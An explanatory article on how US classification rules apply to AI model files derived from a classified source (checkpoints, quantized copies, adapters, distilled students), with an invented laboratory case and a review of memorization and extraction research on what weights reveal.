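# Derivative classification of AI model checkpoints, fine-tunes, quantized copies and distilled models

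## AI model files and the rules for classified information

Derivative classification is the part of the United States secrecy system that covers copies, extracts and restatements. An analyst who summarises a Secret report in a new memo marks the memo Secret to match the report, rather than deciding afresh whether the facts are secret. Officials built this system around documents, where a reviewer can compare the memo with the report to see which sentences came from it.

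Classification rules are harder to apply to an artificial intelligence model, which is a very large file of numbers that no person can read. Engineers also routinely make other files from it, such as copies saved during training, compressed copies, retrained versions, and smaller models that imitate the original. When a government holds a classified model, someone must decide whether each of these files is also classified, and at what level. No public United States document explicitly answers this question, so the person deciding must infer much of the answer from the general rules and a growing body of research on what model files reveal.

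### What is in the file

A language model predicts which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a text. To do this, software turns the text so far into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by, and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. They start out as random values, and training adjusts them in small shifts called steps. For each step, a program gives the model a batch of text, measures how far off its predictions were, and shifts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error.

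After enough training steps, the weights hold grammar, facts and sometimes whole passages of the training text. Researchers call this retention memorization. No single weight corresponds to a particular document, so nobody can open the file and delete a paragraph. But anyone who obtains the file can run the model on their own machines, using mostly public software and no help from its maker.

The source model is the classified model from which someone makes another file or model. The simplest of these to make is a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Engineers save checkpoints at intervals because training runs can last days or weeks and computers fail. Each checkpoint is a complete working model that has had less training than the final one.

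Quantization usually comes after training and can be done without new data. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. To make a 4-bit copy, a program rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and uses a scaling factor for each small block of weights to reduce the error. The quantized copy takes up roughly a quarter of the space, runs on cheaper hardware and is slightly less exact.

A fine-tune is made by training an existing model further on new data, perhaps a few thousand documents on a particular subject. Saving a full new copy for every task takes a lot of storage, so many teams freeze the original weights, train a small set of extra ones and save only those. The resulting file, called an adapter, is often less than one per cent of the size of its base model. It cannot be used without the base model, but anyone who has both can combine them to get the fine-tuned behaviour.

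In distillation, engineers put questions to a teacher model, collect the answers, and train a student model to give the same ones. No weights need to be transferred, and the student is usually smaller and may have a quite different design. Because only the answers are needed, an outsider with permission to query the teacher can attempt distillation without access to any classified file.

### Levels, authorities and guides

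Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for most national security secrets. It has three levels, based on the harm an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, governs Restricted Data, which is information about nuclear weapons and related matters that is classified without an official's decision. To see a classified item, a person must have a clearance at the right level and need the item for their work. Agencies use this need-based rule to divide their most sensitive material into compartments.

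Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. Only original classification authorities can make it. These are the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and the officials to whom they delegate the power. The Defense Department has hundreds of them, according to an August 2026 notice to industry described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Original classification authorities record their decisions in security classification guides, which list what is classified in each programme, at what level and for how long. They can also classify a collection of unclassified items because of what the items reveal together, which matters for models trained only on public text.

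Only an original classification authority can classify information for the first time, and the engineer who saves a checkpoint is almost never one. Everyone else classifies derivatively. A cleared engineer whose new material restates classified information must carry over the source's marking or apply the entry in the classification guide. If the source's marking or a guide clearly covers the new file, the engineer can mark it. If neither does, the engineer should protect the file for the time being and send the question to someone with the authority to answer it.

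It is unclear how often a guide will help. According to Lawrence's summary, the August notice described outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent over-classification, and put the Department's paper backlog at roughly 140 million pages. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), an Air Force suite of AI tools, with a small first deployment within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the Department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. A current, searchable reference would help someone holding an unmarked checkpoint, but only if an official had already made a classification decision about checkpoints.

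### From reading secrets to learning them

Commercial models have run on classified networks for some time without raising the inheritance question very sharply, because of how agencies use them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most closely guarded secrets* (German, 2026) describes a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. Classified documents stay in a secure library, where software indexes them by meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches the part of the library that the analyst may see and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model uses them to answer, and the system often deletes the exchange when the session ends. This process does not change the model's weights. In German's example, an analyst who covers Iraq and asks about China gets no secrets, because the analyst's library has no classified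 documents on China and the model was never trained on any.

Training the model on the documents would end that separation. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the data company Unstructured, told German that if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." Agencies still have a reason to want such a model. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told German that a model can't do the job without learning too much. Models memorize only some of their training text, so German goes too far in writing that the right prompting could reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training. But an agency would have to find out which text its model had memorized before relying on that difference.

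In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies such as OpenAI or xAI could train military versions of their models on classified material. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays the report, which relied on an unnamed US defence official. An accredited data centre would hold both a copy of the model and the classified data, and company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon meant first to test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data, so the plan would for the first time make surveillance reports and battlefield assessments part of a language model's weights.

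The Department would keep ownership of the data under this plan. The Decoder mentions no similar term for the trained weights, and their status is in doubt.

Developments since then have mostly been deployments. In May 2026 the War Department, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to use their AI on its classified networks. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The military version of ChatGPT that followed in late summer is for unclassified work. Fortune (2026) reports that it keeps users' data inside its own environment and does not use the data for training.

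*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. One document reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. Many of the documents are heavily redacted, and if the parties have agreed who controls a model after training on government secrets, that clause may well be among the redactions. Public reporting up to early December 2026 does not confirm either that training on classified text has begun or that the Department has dropped the idea.

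Classified networks already see heavy turnover in models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 10 September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other suppliers, after a dispute over the terms of use. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, wants several models in use at once because the leading model changes so often. If the Pentagon had fine-tuned Anthropic's models on Secret reports, someone would have had to decide the classification of every checkpoint, copy and adapter left on the servers, and then do the same for each replacement model.

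### What official guidance covers

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the executive branch, addressed AI in a notice of 30 March 2026. ISOO (2026) treats Executive Order 13526 as the order in force, and no replacement seems to have appeared since. The notice's firmest provision bars agency staff from entering or uploading classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for classified material. ISOO also advises agencies to consult their classification staff and their information and security officers before allowing classified information on any AI system.

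The notice then sorts AI systems by how they handle new information. An open system takes in new inputs and may change as a result. A closed system behaves the same way until a developer or administrator alters it, and ISOO's examples include pre-trained models that receive no updates. An asymmetric system takes in outside information but does not pass on what its users tell it. ISOO nearly addresses the inheritance question when it notes that open systems may update their "internal parameters" in response to new information. Parameters include the weights, so a secret could enter the weights through such an update, but ISOO does not say how this would affect a model's classification. It does require agencies to follow the existing order and regulations in full when they handle classified information on AI systems, which implies that model files are not exempt. Agencies must work out for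 themselves how the rules apply to those files.

The Defense Department's longer guidance, the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), approaches the subject through computer security. It "does not delve into classification differences", except for a reminder that systems for the most tightly compartmented intelligence must follow existing policy. Several passages are still relevant to model files. People planning the security of training data should consider the risks of aggregating information and discuss them with the data's owners and the "relevant classification authorities". Records of where data came from should help in categorising the resulting AI system. The guide also says that disposal at the end of a system's life should cover the weights as well as the data, test results and software containers, because these systems have absorbed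 so much information.

This comes closer to treating weights as a carrier of sensitive data than anything in the ISOO notice, but it is still advice about security controls and disposal. An organisation can wipe a disk of unclassified weights as a precaution, so wiping a disk does not show whether the weights on it were classified. Categorising a system means judging the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and it does not replace a decision by a classification authority. It would also be unwise to base a classification decision on the guide's sentence describing an AI model as consisting of an algorithm and a data set. Read literally, that sentence would mean that every model contains its training data, but it comes from a passage about which parts of a system need authorisation to operate.

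The appendices list threats that the Department draws largely from a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some involve the training data: an intruder can use stolen data to build a substitute model, or work out from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training set. Others involve the model as a whole, including extracting it, replicating it and training a proxy for it. The Department therefore recognises that a model can leak its data and that an adversary can copy a model by using it. The recommended controls for models include provenance, meaning a record of origin, and the sanitization of storage media. However, the control for responding to information spills appears only for the underlying infrastructure, although a model trained on misplaced classified text may be the hardest part of a spill to clean up.

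The Department also recommends keeping models in a secure catalogue where other teams can find them and fine-tune them for new tasks. Anyone who follows that advice with a classified model will soon have several related files.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a more recent presidential memo, from June 2026, directs agencies to protect the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. An agency can guard a file closely without classifying it, as companies do with their own model weights.

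### An invented example

In this fictional case, a government laboratory downloads a public language model with 70 billion parameters. It trains the model further on 20,000 intelligence reports, all marked Secret, for 2,000 steps. Each step uses ten reports, so the run uses each report once. The laboratory saves a checkpoint at the start and after every 500 steps, and the checkpoint from step 2,000 is the finished model.

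Engineers then make a 4-bit copy of the finished model for a smaller server. A second team goes back to the public model, freezes its weights and trains an adapter on the same 20,000 reports. A third team needs a model that runs on a laptop, so it trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on the finished model's answers to a large set of questions, without using the reports themselves.

| File | How the laboratory makes it | Reports used directly in training | Approximate size |
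|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, step 0 | Saves the public model unchanged | None | 140 GB |
| Checkpoint, step 500 | Saves the weights during the run | 5,000 | 140 GB |
| Checkpoint, step 1,000 | Saves the weights during the run | 10,000 | 140 GB |
| Checkpoint, step 1,500 | Saves the weights during the run | 15,000 | 140 GB |
| Checkpoint, step 2,000 | Saves the finished model | 20,000 | 140 GB |
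| 4-bit copy | Rounds the weights from step 2,000 | None beyond those behind step 2,000 | 35 GB |
| Adapter | Trains 200 million extra weights beside the frozen public model | 20,000 | 0.4 GB |
| Student | Trains on the finished model's answers | None | 16 GB |

Each file takes two bytes per weight, except the 4-bit copy, which takes half a byte per weight plus a little more for the scaling factors. The file from step 0 holds the same weights that anyone can download. The reports are Secret because an original classification authority decided that the information in them was Secret. Nobody has yet made any decision about the model.

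## Deciding why the source model is classified and which rule applies

A new model file inherits a classification only if it retains whatever made its source classified. The engineers in the invented laboratory therefore need to know why a model is classified before they can mark anything made from it. There are three likely answers. The model's weights may reveal classified training data. An original classification authority may have classified the weights, or the model's capabilities, in their own right. Or the model may be unclassified but stored on a classified computer system, where staff handle every file at the system's level.

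### The order of work

In the Defense Department, any cleared person who creates the material can classify it derivatively. They need training but no personal grant of authority. The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), a manual last revised in January 2025, sets out the procedure for documents. For a model file, it comes to this:

1. List what the file came from, including the parent model and the training data.
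2. Find out why each classified source is classified.
3. Work out what classified information the new file "contains or reveals", which is the manual's test.
4. Compare that information with the programme's classification guide or with the source's markings. If the guide and a source document disagree about the same item, follow the guide. If two guides disagree, protect the file at the higher level and ask the authorities who issued them.
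5. Mark the file, and attach a list of sources if there is more than one.
6. If no guide or source covers the file, protect it and send the question to an original classification authority.

The manual forbids people to classify from memory or from "general rules" about broad classes of information. A laboratory policy that everything trained on Secret reports is Secret looks very much like such a rule, unless an original classification authority has approved it. The manual also warns that restating information can change its classification level or remove the need to classify it. So the engineer has to consider each kind of file, although one approved decision could cover every checkpoint from a training run.

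### Finding the reason

The best place to find out why a source model is classified is its own marking. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the binding directive codified at 32 CFR part 2001, requires an original classification authority's marking to name that official and include a "Reason" line, which cites one of eight categories in the executive order. A derivative classifier's marking has a "Derived From" line instead, which names a source document or a guide.

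A "Reason" line on a model file means someone decided to classify the model itself. A "Derived From" line cites either the training documents or a guide. If it cites a guide, the engineer has to check whether the guide's entry covers the model or only its data. If the file has only a banner showing the network's level, probably nobody has classified the model.

If the source model is classified because of its training documents, the reason is that someone might be able to recover their contents from the weights. The level and duration come from the documents, not from the model's capability. A new file therefore inherits the marking if it still reveals the documents' contents, and this basis for the marking would disappear if the agency declassified all 20,000 reports. Both conclusions are inferences from rules written for documents.

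An official can classify a model even if none of its training data was classified. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for original classification. An official with the authority must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must also fall within one of the order's eight categories, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. A model unusually good at finding flaws in military networks could fall within the category for national security technology or the one for system vulnerabilities.

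The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) lists questions for the official to consider, including whether only the United States has the capability, how long other countries would need to match it, and whether those countries know how far the work has progressed. The manual's examples of Secret-level harm include the compromise of significant technological developments relating to national security. Its examples for Top Secret include the release of state-of-the-art developments vital to national security.

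When an authority has classified a model, whether the models derived from it are also classified depends on the wording of the decision. If the decision covers the ability to find network flaws, it applies to a compressed copy that keeps this ability but may not apply to a retrained version that has lost it. If the decision covers only "the weights", someone will have to ask whether that means one file or every file derived from it.

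Officials have less freedom to classify a company's own model. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 manual, the government may not classify the product of a contractor's independent research, done without access to related classified information, unless it first acquires a proprietary interest or the contractor asks for classification. An agency that only pays to use a commercial model would probably struggle to use the model's capabilities as grounds for classifying the supplier's weights.

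### Unclassified models on classified systems

A probable example comes from the nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the laboratory, published its own version. OpenAI describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at the agency's laboratories, which also include Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

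Suppose these are the ordinary commercial weights and they are frozen, meaning nobody trains them further. If a scientist asks the model a secret question, the question, the answer and any saved log may be classified, but the weights don't change, so they hold nothing they didn't hold on arrival. In the terms of ISOO's March 2026 notice, this is a closed system.

The closest written rule concerns hardware. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 manual, nobody can classify an unmodified commercial item, even when it is a critical part of a classified product, but the item's association with a particular programme may still reveal something classified. By analogy, the weights of a frozen commercial model would stay unclassified, while the fact that a weapons project relies on that model could be classified. The analogy is limited because a model, unlike a circuit board, can retain information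 from documents used to train it.

The system's level still determines how people handle the file. ISOO's directive has a similar rule for databases. If software cannot determine the right marking for query results, the page must show the highest level of anything in the database and carry a warning that nobody may use it as a source for derivative classification. The rule for chat rooms is similar. A network banner on a model file seems to be the same kind of label. It is a reason to handle the file carefully, but an engineer can't cite it to classify a fine-tune.

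Taking the file off the system requires a separate review. Security offices generally treat a writable drive as classified at the level of any classified system it has been connected to, because the system could have written anything to the drive. To move a less sensitive file to a lower network, an authorised person normally checks the contents and copies the file to clean media, following a procedure approved for that system. The details vary between agencies. The usual checks are for classified words and hidden data, and they aren't much use on model weights, which are billions of numbers.

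For a frozen model, staff can instead compare the file's cryptographic hash with one they recorded before the file arrived. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, so a match shows that nobody has altered the weights. It is often easier to leave the copy where it is and get another from the supplier.

### What counts as derivative classification

Section 2.1 of Obama's order requires a source's markings to be carried forward. Section 6.1 defines derivative classification as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" already classified information, and marking the new material to match the source. Classifying something by applying a classification guide also counts.

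A weights file counts as a document under the order, which defines a document as any recorded information, whatever the medium or method of recording. It is harder to decide whether training a model on a Secret report generates the report's information "in new form".

On a broad reading, weights trained on the 20,000 Secret reports are always classified. A program computed the weights from the reports, so they are the reports in another form, even if nobody can recover a sentence from them. This reading is easy to apply and errs on the side of secrecy. But a program could also compute the total number of pages in the reports, and nobody would call that number Secret merely because of its source.

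On a narrow reading, the weights fall under the rule only to the extent that someone could recover or infer classified information from them. This reading fits the wording better because the definition concerns classified information, not everything computed from it. It also matches the Defense Department's "contains or reveals" test. But nobody can check what the weights reveal by reading them, and failing to extract a secret does not show that it is absent.

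The narrow reading of the rule is more convincing. In practice, a careful classifier will often reach the same result as the broad reading, by presuming that weights trained on classified text reveal some of it until there is good evidence that they don't. The order doesn't contain this presumption, though it is a sensible policy.

Under section 6.1, duplicating classified information is not derivative classification, and the Defense Department's 2012 manual also excludes photocopying and electronic reproduction. An engineer who copies the finished weights to a backup server makes no new classification decision, so the copy keeps the original's classification and marking. The same should apply when a program converts the weights to another file format without changing any values, though this is an inference.

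### Carrying markings forward

Under section 2001.22 of ISOO's directive, the derivative classifier marks the material with their name and position, the source or guide, the declassification date, the overall classification level and the date of origin. They don't copy the original authority's reason for classifying.

A document derived from several sources takes the highest classification level of the information in it and the longest duration of any source. Its "Derived From" line reads "Multiple Sources", and the person classifying it attaches a list of the sources. For a model, the record of training files that engineers already keep could serve as this list. The "Derived From" line of a later fine-tune should name the model file, not repeat "Multiple Sources", so that a reader can trace the sources one step at a time.

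Under these rules, one report can determine both the level and the duration of classification for a model trained on thousands. If 19,999 reports are Confidential and one is Secret, and the classifier presumes that the weights may reveal any of them, the weights are Secret. Ordinary classification lasts at most 25 years from the date of origin, but information that would identify a confidential human source gets the marking 50X1-HUM and can stay classified for up to 75 years. The directive ranks that marking above any ordinary date, so one such report is enough to put it on the whole model.

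The order requires derivative classifiers, where practicable, to move a small classified portion of a document into a separate addendum. Nobody can do that to a trained model, so an agency that wants a less restricted model should remove the most sensitive reports before training it.

Classifiers must also mark each paragraph or other portion of a document with its own level. Weights have no such portions, and the directive requires markings on electronic information only as far as they are practical. It also allows the marking to be left off a video or image file if adding it would make the file unusable, as long as recipients learn the file's status another way. Many formats for model weights have a text header where the marking could go. Engineers can repeat it in the file name and in an accompanying document.

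The directive has lighter rules for working papers, which are materials in any medium that their makers expect to revise before finishing them. Files from an unfinished training run seem to fit this definition. Working papers must be dated, marked with the highest classification level of their contents and protected at that level. They need full markings once someone releases them outside the originating activity, files them permanently or keeps them for more than 180 days.

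### When no guide covers the file

When an engineer refers a file that no guide or source covers, section 1.3 of Obama's order gives the agency with authority over the subject 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The engineer may mark the file tentatively in the meantime. The Defense Department requires a final decision within 180 days of the first draft, and nobody there may use the tentatively marked material as a source for derivative classification until that decision is made.

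This last restriction matters for models because people build on them quickly. If a team trains an adapter on tentatively marked weights, it can't cite those weights in the adapter's marking. In its first referral, the laboratory should therefore describe every kind of file it expects to make from the model and ask for a decision on each.

Under the order, officials also should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and if the doubt is about the level, they should choose the lower one. These rules guide the authority's final decision, but they don't allow an engineer to treat the file as unclassified while waiting for that decision.

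### Challenging a marking

Anyone authorised to hold a file can challenge its marking as too strict or too lax. The Department of Defense encourages people to raise the matter informally first. A formal challenge must be in writing, and Defense Department staff must identify the information and explain why they think the marking is wrong. The agency has 60 days to respond or to say when it will. If it hasn't responded after 120 days, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials from several agencies. During the dispute, Defense Department staff protect the file at its current level or the proposed one, whichever is higher. Agencies may not punish people for challenges made in good faith.

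A ruling by the panel on a single model could have wide effects. ISOO (2026) confirmed in August that the panel's decisions set a precedent for the information concerned, and that agencies must update their guides to reflect them. But an insider would have to start the case, because ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* describes challenges as an internal mechanism. Members of the public mostly use mandatory declassification review instead to seek the release of particular information.

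### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. Anything within the definition is classified automatically, and Obama's order does not override this.

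The definition of Restricted Data depends on subject matter and does not require the government to own or control the information. If a model can give its user information that meets the definition, that information is Restricted Data whether the model memorized it from a secret report or pieced it together from public physics papers. By inference, weights that reveal it need the same protection, even if complete records show that no classified file went into training.

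The Energy Department decides what counts as Restricted Data under a government-wide regulation, 10 CFR part 1045. Its own staff and contractors also follow DOE Order 475.2B, which has specially trained derivative classifiers review potentially classified material. An engineer outside the department who suspects that a model reveals weapons data should ask for a review by someone trained to classify Restricted Data, because an ordinary programme guide may not cover it.

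ISOO's directive discourages combining Restricted Data with other classified information in the same document. A document that combines them cannot have a date on its "Declassify On" line, and nobody may use it as a source for derivative classification unless each portion has its own marking. Nobody can mark the portions of a weights file, so if a laboratory trained a model on both kinds of information, anyone who later made a fine-tune from it would have to classify the fine-tune from the guides and the original reports. The same rules apply to Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name.

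A network approved for Secret information may still not be approved for Restricted Data. The Department of Defense's 2012 manual sets interim safeguards for Restricted Data on SIPRNET, the military's main Secret network. Systems need specific accreditation for such data, and users must password-protect stored files. The manual bars three categories of especially sensitive weapons information, Sigma 14, 15 and 20, from the network.

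### What a guide for a model should list

A good classification guide would spare engineers most of these judgements. The Department of Defense's 2025 manual requires a guide to state precisely each element of information that needs protection, with its level, the reason, a declassification date or event and any limits on sharing. Each element must have a single level, so a guide cannot use ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" or the phrase "at a minimum". If an element's level depends on another detail, the guide needs a separate entry for each case. It should also list what is unclassified.

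Each classified entry comes with short explanations of the value of protecting the information, the damage that disclosure would do, and how to refer to the subject in unclassified terms.

The manual's checklists have no line for model weights. They run through things like range, thrust and burn rate, and their one question about AI is whether a capability is susceptible to data aggregation by it. An authority writing a guide for the invented laboratory would have to go further. Following the manual's principles, it should have separate entries for:

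- the name of the public model and its unmodified weights;
- weights trained on the Secret reports, including checkpoints from before and after the first report;
- compressed copies;
- adapters without their base model;
- student models trained on the finished model's answers;
- the list of reports used in training;
- test results that show what the model can do or where it fails.

The entries need thresholds that an engineer can apply without asking anyone, such as "weights from any training run that has used at least one Secret report" rather than "sensitive model files". The authority should also decide whether the collection reveals more than its parts do separately.

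The manual requires a review of each guide at least every five years, and sooner if the programme changes significantly, which an AI programme could easily do several times a year. Guides can be slow to change, so when a decision is urgent, the authority can sign an interim memo with the same table of entries and has a year to incorporate it into the guide.

### A decision table and a sample marking

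| What the engineer finds | What to do with the new file | Rule or inference |
|---|---|---|
| The file is an exact copy of a classified file | Keep the same marking | Rule |
| A guide entry clearly covers the file | Follow the guide, even if a source document's marking differs | Defense Department rule |
| The source is classified because of its training data, and the new file may reveal that data | Carry forward the highest level and longest duration | Rule if the file does reveal the data; inference if the engineer only presumes it |
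| An authority has classified the source model or its abilities, but the decision does not clearly cover the new file | Protect the file at the source's level and refer the question | Rule to protect and refer; the interim level is an inference |
| The source is an unclassified model on a classified system, and nobody has trained it or the new file on classified data | Treat the file as unclassified in itself, but handle it at the system's level until a transfer review | Inference from the rules on commercial hardware and database labels |
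| The file reveals Restricted Data | Apply the Energy Department's rules, whatever the file's lineage | Statute for the information; inference for the weights |

The laboratory's finished weights belong in the row on training data. Suppose that the longest-lasting classification among the 20,000 reports ends on 30 November 2051, and that none of them contains Restricted Data or would identify a human source. A marking for the file from step 2,000 could then read:

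```
SECRET
Classified By:  J. Rivera, Lead Engineer, Model Development Group
Derived From:   Multiple Sources
Declassify On:  20511130
Date of origin: 20261201
```

The list of all 20,000 reports goes with the file. Because the marking is based on a presumption that the weights reveal something in those reports, the engineer should also ask the original classification authority for a guide entry. Once the entry exists, the "Derived From" line can cite the guide.

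## Testing whether weights reveal classified training data

The hypothetical laboratory marked its finished weights Secret because it presumed that someone could use them to recover information from the 20,000 reports. If nobody could, the derivative rule would not apply and the marking would have no basis. The laboratory can test this presumption more thoroughly than any outsider because it has the weights, the reports and the public model it started from.

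*Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505), a 2025 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires each intelligence agency's chief AI officer to decide whether there is a reasonable chance that an AI system could reveal or reconstruct classified data it has encountered. The directive leaves the method to later guidelines. It is now in the Office's online archive, so readers should confirm that it is still in force before relying on it.

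### How the tests work

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which happens when the model reproduces a memorized passage in its output. Only memorized passages can be extracted, but a model may have memorized passages that nobody has yet extracted.

In the usual extraction test, the tester takes a passage of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, long enough that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

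The simplest version looks only at the model's single most likely continuation, so each passage either passes or fails. A newer version calculates how likely the model is to produce the right words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the tester multiplies together the probabilities of the 50 correct ones:

```
p = p1 × p2 × p3 × ... × p50
```

Even if each of the 50 correct tokens has a probability of 90 per cent, their product, *p*, is only about 0.5 per cent. A value much above zero is therefore a strong sign of memorization. The tester can get all 50 probabilities by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000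 attempts.

A good test also needs a negative control, in which the same procedure is run on text the model can't have memorized. Cooper and colleagues used books published after the models' training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage in one 2025 novel reached a probability of even a ten-trillionth of one per cent. The laboratory could do something similar by keeping a few hundred Secret reports out of training. It should also run every test on the unmodified public model. If that model can already complete a passage, the words are either public or easy to guess.

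A membership test checks only whether the model was trained on a particular text. The tester measures the model's error in predicting the text, and an unusually low error, below a set cutoff, suggests that the text was in the training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) scored this kind of test on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In some cases the test scored 0.97 on models from which they could not extract any training passages. Membership tests become less accurate as the training set grows. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.96 with 19 million training examples to 0.55 with 171 million.

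A tester needs a report's full text to run a membership test, so someone without the report can't use the test to learn what it contains. The result might still reveal something classified, because a foreign service with a leaked document of doubtful origin could use the test to find out whether the agency had the document too.

Neither test covers cases where a model paraphrases classified information. This is a serious gap because derivative classification applies to paraphrases too. To check for them, testers need a list of the classified facts in the reports and several differently worded questions about each fact.

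| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The start of a real passage | The weights hold the passage, provided the controls are negative | This prompt and method did not recover those words |
| Membership | The whole text | The text was probably in the training data | Very little if the training set was large |
| Factual questions | A list of classified facts | The model reveals the fact, provided the public model cannot answer | These questions did not bring it out |

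### How much the model could hold

Morris and colleagues also measured how much a model can store. They trained small models from scratch on random strings of tokens. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict it better by storing it. As they added more strings, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off. They took this plateau as the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space held no training data.

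For the laboratory's model, the calculation is:

```
70 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits
252 billion bits ÷ 8             = 31.5 gigabytes
```

If the 20,000 reports average 1,500 words each, they contain 30 million words, or about 180 megabytes of plain text. The model could store about 175 times that much text, or more if it compressed the text.

The 31.5-gigabyte figure is a large extrapolation, because the models in the capacity experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Other estimates go lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from an experiment with random labels. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the laboratory's model could hold 7 gigabytes, nearly 40 times the size of the reports. Much of that space presumably holds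 what the model learned from public text, but the reports would take up only a small part of it.

We therefore can't determine from capacity whether the model kept all of the reports, some of them or none. The models in the capacity experiment had far more chances to memorize their data than the laboratory's model did. Each trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, enough to go through even a set of 8 million strings about 250 times, while the laboratory's model trained on each report only once. A total for the whole model also doesn't show how the storage is divided. Two models could each hold 10 megabytes of report text, one as scattered phrases from thousands of reports and the other as the complete text of the thousand most sensitive.

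A capacity estimate would be more useful for a file too small to hold the reports, but the laboratory's adapter may not be small enough. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for an adapter on one small model, possibly an underestimate. At that rate, the laboratory adapter's 200 million weights could hold about 50 megabytes, which might be enough for all the reports when compressed.

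### What researchers have recovered

The best evidence on what training data real models retain comes from copyright research, because authors and publishers want to know whether models contain their books. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The team tested overlapping 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one about every ten characters.

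Most of the models had memorized very little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size as the laboratory's model. On average, the team could extract only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen Books3 passages from it, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, passages covering 43 per cent of the text had at least an even chance of coming out word for word. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, the figure was 0.12 per cent. The researchers then gave the model only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used a short program to keep asking for more text. The model produced nearly the whole first *Harry Potter* novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

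An agency that tested a random sample of its reports could easily take false reassurance from this average. A rate of 0.6 per cent could include a few complete reports, and one of them might be the most damaging in the archive.

Repetition partly explains why models reproduce some books more than others. Famous books and quotations appear on many websites, so they appear many times in training data. Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 Barack Obama speech that are quoted in one such book. In an intelligence archive, the equivalents would be standard warnings, background paragraphs that analysts copy between reports, and facts that appear in dozens of reports. Even if each report is used only once in training, these may be repeated many times. Removing duplicates before training reduces the problem,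 but software that matches text will miss the same secret stated in different words.

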